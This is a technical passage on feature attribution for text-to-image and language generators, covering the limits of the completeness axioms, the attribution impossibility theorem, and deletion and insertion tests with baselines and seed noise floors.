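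Deleting "red" barely changes the picture, and the value of 0.1 predicts this best. Kong and colleagues tested this on real photographs. They used a deterministic sampler to turn each photograph into the starting noise that would reproduce it, then generated the image again with one word left out of the caption. The size of the change correlated at 0.34 with the information that the word added to the rest of the caption, and at 0.24 with attention. For individual pixels, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.21.

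Information predicts the effect of leaving out a word better than attention does, but it is still a weak predictor, as its correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation between images. In one photograph of a woman in a hospital, leaving out "bed" had no effect, as the word's low information value suggested, although attention highlighted the bed. Leaving out a word that carried little information changed little, but when the word carried a lot, the change could spread across the whole image in ways that neither measure predicted. Attention outlines objects slightly better, with an overlap of 35.4 per cent against 33.6 for information, and combining the two raises this to 42.8.

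Dewan and colleagues also report cases where the information measure fails. In a picture with a laptop and a mouse, "mouse" had a high information value even given the other words, but removing it left the image almost unchanged, while removing "laptop" changed it drastically. The redundancy map had marked "mouse" as redundant. They show only selected examples, so it is unknown how often redundancy would beat the simpler measure across a large set of prompts.

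## What the axioms guarantee and how attributions are tested

The axioms behind Integrated Gradients and Shapley values guarantee much less than users often assume. They don't rule out attributions that predict the effect of an edit badly, as the information measure did for "mouse".

### What completeness settles

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions. It says little about the individual shares. Take three scores that depend on two prompt words, with each word going from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

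| Score | Attribution of each word | Drop after deleting one word | Drop after deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on all three, and every axiom holds. But completeness guarantees only the last column, so a user who sees two attributions of 1/2 can't tell whether deleting one word will destroy the result or leave it unchanged.

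Individual attributions can be absurd even when their total is exactly right. The score $0.01 \sin(100(x_1 - x_2))$ always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. On the straight path, the two inputs stay equal as each increases by 1, so the gradient is constant at 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The Integrated Gradients attributions are therefore 1 and −1, which add up to the correct score difference of 0. The Shapley values are about −0.005 for $x_1$ and 0.005 for $x_2$.

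*Explainability is NOT a Game* argues that even exactly computed Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva respond by redefining SHAP scores while keeping them Shapley values, which suggests that the fault lies in the value function.

The axioms determine the attribution in the simplest case, where a score depends on only one feature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if attributions satisfy completeness and ignored features get zero, that feature's attribution must be the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. The attribution therefore contains no information about the score at any other point.

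### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether a user can infer a model's local counterfactual behaviour from an attribution, meaning how the score would respond if a feature changed somewhat. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help.

The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Here, linear means that when a score is a sum of functions of one feature each, the method explains each function separately. The theorem also assumes that the models under consideration are varied enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, where the baseline lies, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

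One feature is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- Model A computes $f(x) = x$.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1.

A and B both score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. If the feature increases to 1.1, A's score rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.9.

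Now suppose that, given an attribution of 1, a rule predicts with probability $p$ that the score will rise. The rule is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$. These sum to 1 whatever $p$ is, so no such rule does better than a coin toss on average across A and B. The example extends to more features if each model is a sum of single-feature functions, because linearity keeps their attributions separate.

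The theorem is sometimes misread. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP do satisfy both premises, and the theorem limits what users can infer from the results. (A separate paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), does claim a conflict between requirements: no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear.)

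### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues name some exceptions. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the change in that feature gives the slope, which is the same everywhere. For infinitesimally small changes, the ordinary gradient describes how the output responds.

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved than model B, but this helps only if someone can say how much better. Suppose the developer of a one-feature model guarantees that its slope never changes at a rate above 1.5. An attribution of 1 is the average slope between baseline and input, so the slope at the input must lie between 0.25 and 1.75, and a small increase in the feature will raise the score. This guarantee rules out model B. Such a guarantee is hard to give for a large generator, and the steep gradients that *Jacobian Scopes* plotted for LLaMA suggest that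 any valid limit would be too loose to help.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it form a less complex set than those consistent with the prediction alone. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones, and gradients are informative only when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be low. An explanation can also become informative if the developer guarantees that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. The standard is demanding, since an explanation can rule out many models and still count as uninformative.

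Another reply is that the theorem concerns small changes, which prompt users rarely ask about. They want to know what happens if they delete a word, which moves its vector all the way to the baseline if deletion is the chosen form of absence. With a single player, completeness gives the effect of deletion exactly. With two words, the table above shows that it doesn't, unless the user treats both as one player. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping by proving that ordinary attributions fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and by giving a positive result for attributions to groups.

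Bilodeau and colleagues give the most practical reply, showing that repeated queries to the model can answer a question once the user has specified it. Running the model at 1.1 immediately distinguishes A from B. For a generator, the equivalent is to make the edit and look at the result, which takes one generation per edit and seed. Attributions are still useful for deciding which edits to try first.

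### Does a large residual escape the theorem?

Nguyen argues that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, because completeness fails there. This is partly right. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is complete only under regularity conditions, which expert routing breaks, so the method is incomplete on such a model.

A gap can also come from using too few points on the path, in which case the method is complete but the program approximates it badly. OLMoE's residual probably has both causes, as the runs with frozen routing suggest.

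In either case, an attribution doesn't become more informative when the theorem's premises no longer hold. Suppose we add a jump of 1 at $x = 0.3$ to both A and B. Both scores now rise by 2 between baseline and input, but Integrated Gradients still returns 1 for each, so the residual is 50 per cent. The method is no longer complete, but its user still can't tell from the attributions that A rises near the input and B falls. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested incomplete methods on images and found that these, too, were often close to random guessing.

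Coarse sums with more than one point have the same problem, because slopes at different points on the path can cancel. A sum with a single point, taken at the input itself, is Input × Gradient. For the original model B, this gives −1. The true score difference is 1, so the gap is 200 per cent, but −1 correctly shows that a small increase in the input would lower the score.

### Deletion and insertion tests

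Since the axioms can't show that an attribution is useful, researchers test it on the model. A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly, so the average score (the area under the curve) is low. An insertion test starts with every feature absent and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a high average.

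In the toy model that writes "noir" or "blanc", the probability of "noir" is 0.88 with the full prompt. Deleting "black" lowers it to 0.27, and then deleting "dog" lowers it to 0.12, for an average of 0.42 over the three prompts. Deleting "dog" first gives 0.73 and then 0.12, for an average of 0.58. A random order averages 0.50. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both rank "black" first, which gives the lower average, so both pass the deletion test.

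For generators, Nguyen proposes that the test should change only the features that could receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the attribution divided among them. Otherwise, the test can reject a correct attribution. In the earlier toy vocabulary, "French" had the largest attribution for the logit of "noir" but no effect on its log-probability. A test that deleted "French" first and measured the log-probability would show no change and wrongly reject the logit attribution.

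The rule also determines what the program has to run:

- If the attribution explains the probability of an answer, the test removes prompt words and re-scores the original answer. For a diffusion language model, Nguyen notes that this means running the whole denoising chain.
- If the attribution explains a classifier's score for a generated image, the test generates a new image from each shortened prompt, with the same seeds and the same classifier.
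- If the players are denoising stages, deleting words tests nothing. The program has to remove or disturb a stage and run the rest of the chain.

Nguyen applied both tests to the OLMoE attributions, changing up to 12 positions per target token and comparing each ranking with five random orders. The attribution ranking beat the random ones on 91 per cent of targets under deletion and 78 per cent under insertion. An uninformative ranking should win about half the time. Targets with larger completeness residuals tended to have slightly worse rankings, with Spearman correlations between residual size and success of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Residual size therefore accounts for only about 7 and 5 per cent of the variation in ranks.

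A weak link is expected because these tests use only the order of the attributions. Halving every attribution creates a residual of 50 per cent but doesn't change the test result. The attributions in the sine example have no residual, yet they rank two nearly irrelevant inputs as far apart as if they mattered. The correlations might also have been stronger on a model whose residuals varied more, since OLMoE's are mostly large.

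Random orders are a weak baseline, so beating them does not show that a ranking is correct. Nguyen therefore overstates the result in concluding that judging these attributions by completeness would reject rankings that the test shows to be correct. The features include the generated words just before the target, and an order that put the most recent words first might also beat random orders. Comparing the attributions with that order would show how much the gradients add.

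### When the test repeats the attribution's mistake

A deletion test has to remove features, so it requires a choice of baseline, just as the attribution does. If both use the same baseline and it is unlike the model's training data, the test can appear to confirm a wrong attribution.

Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing "the" with a zero vector lowers the log-probability of a model's answer by 4, while deleting the word from the text lowers it by only 0.1. An attribution with a zero baseline may then rank "the" first, and a test that inserts zero vectors will support that ranking. But a user, who can only delete words, will see almost no effect from removing it.

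Besides validity, Madsen and colleagues require agreement: the attribution must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. The zero-vector test shows that an attribution can have agreement without validity. Agreement is stricter than a ranking test because it compares sizes. The attributions for $x_1 x_2$ do not satisfy agreement at any tolerance below 1/2.

Masked diffusion models can use their mask token for a valid test. For other models, a sensible precaution is to repeat the test and remove words in a way the attribution didn't use, such as deleting them from the text or replacing them with other words that fit. If a ranking passes only with the baseline used to compute it, it probably reflects how the model handles that baseline.

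### A noise floor for regenerated outputs

When a test regenerates the output, the score also changes between seeds. The noise floor is how much a test result varies when the prompt stays the same. An apparent effect smaller than the noise floor is not evidence that a word matters.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether "small" affects the hat in "a small dog wearing a red hat". These figures are also invented. An image from the full prompt gets a classifier score of 0.74 for "hat". An image made without "small", from a different seed, gets 0.62, an apparent effect of 0.12. But scores for the unchanged prompt have a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds, so the difference between two such images has a standard deviation of

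$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.15 \approx 0.21$$

The apparent effect of deleting "small" is little more than half of that.

The developer then generates 20 images from each prompt, and the scores average 0.70 and 0.67. The drop of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.047, so it still can't be distinguished from zero. If the true effect is 0.03, the developer needs 200 images per prompt to reduce the standard error to half the effect. Using the same seeds for both prompts reduces this to 40 images per prompt if the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8.

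With shared seeds, the developer should measure the floor by how much the drop varies from one seed to the next. Rerunning the unchanged prompt with the same seed reproduces the same image, so comparing the two images always gives zero.

Ranking words by noisy scores makes the top word's effect look larger than it is. If none of the seven words affected the hat, and the developer generated 20 images with separate seeds for each shortened prompt, the largest of the seven apparent drops would still average about 0.045. A deletion test that reused those images would confirm the ranking, so the test should use new seeds that weren't used to compute the attributions.
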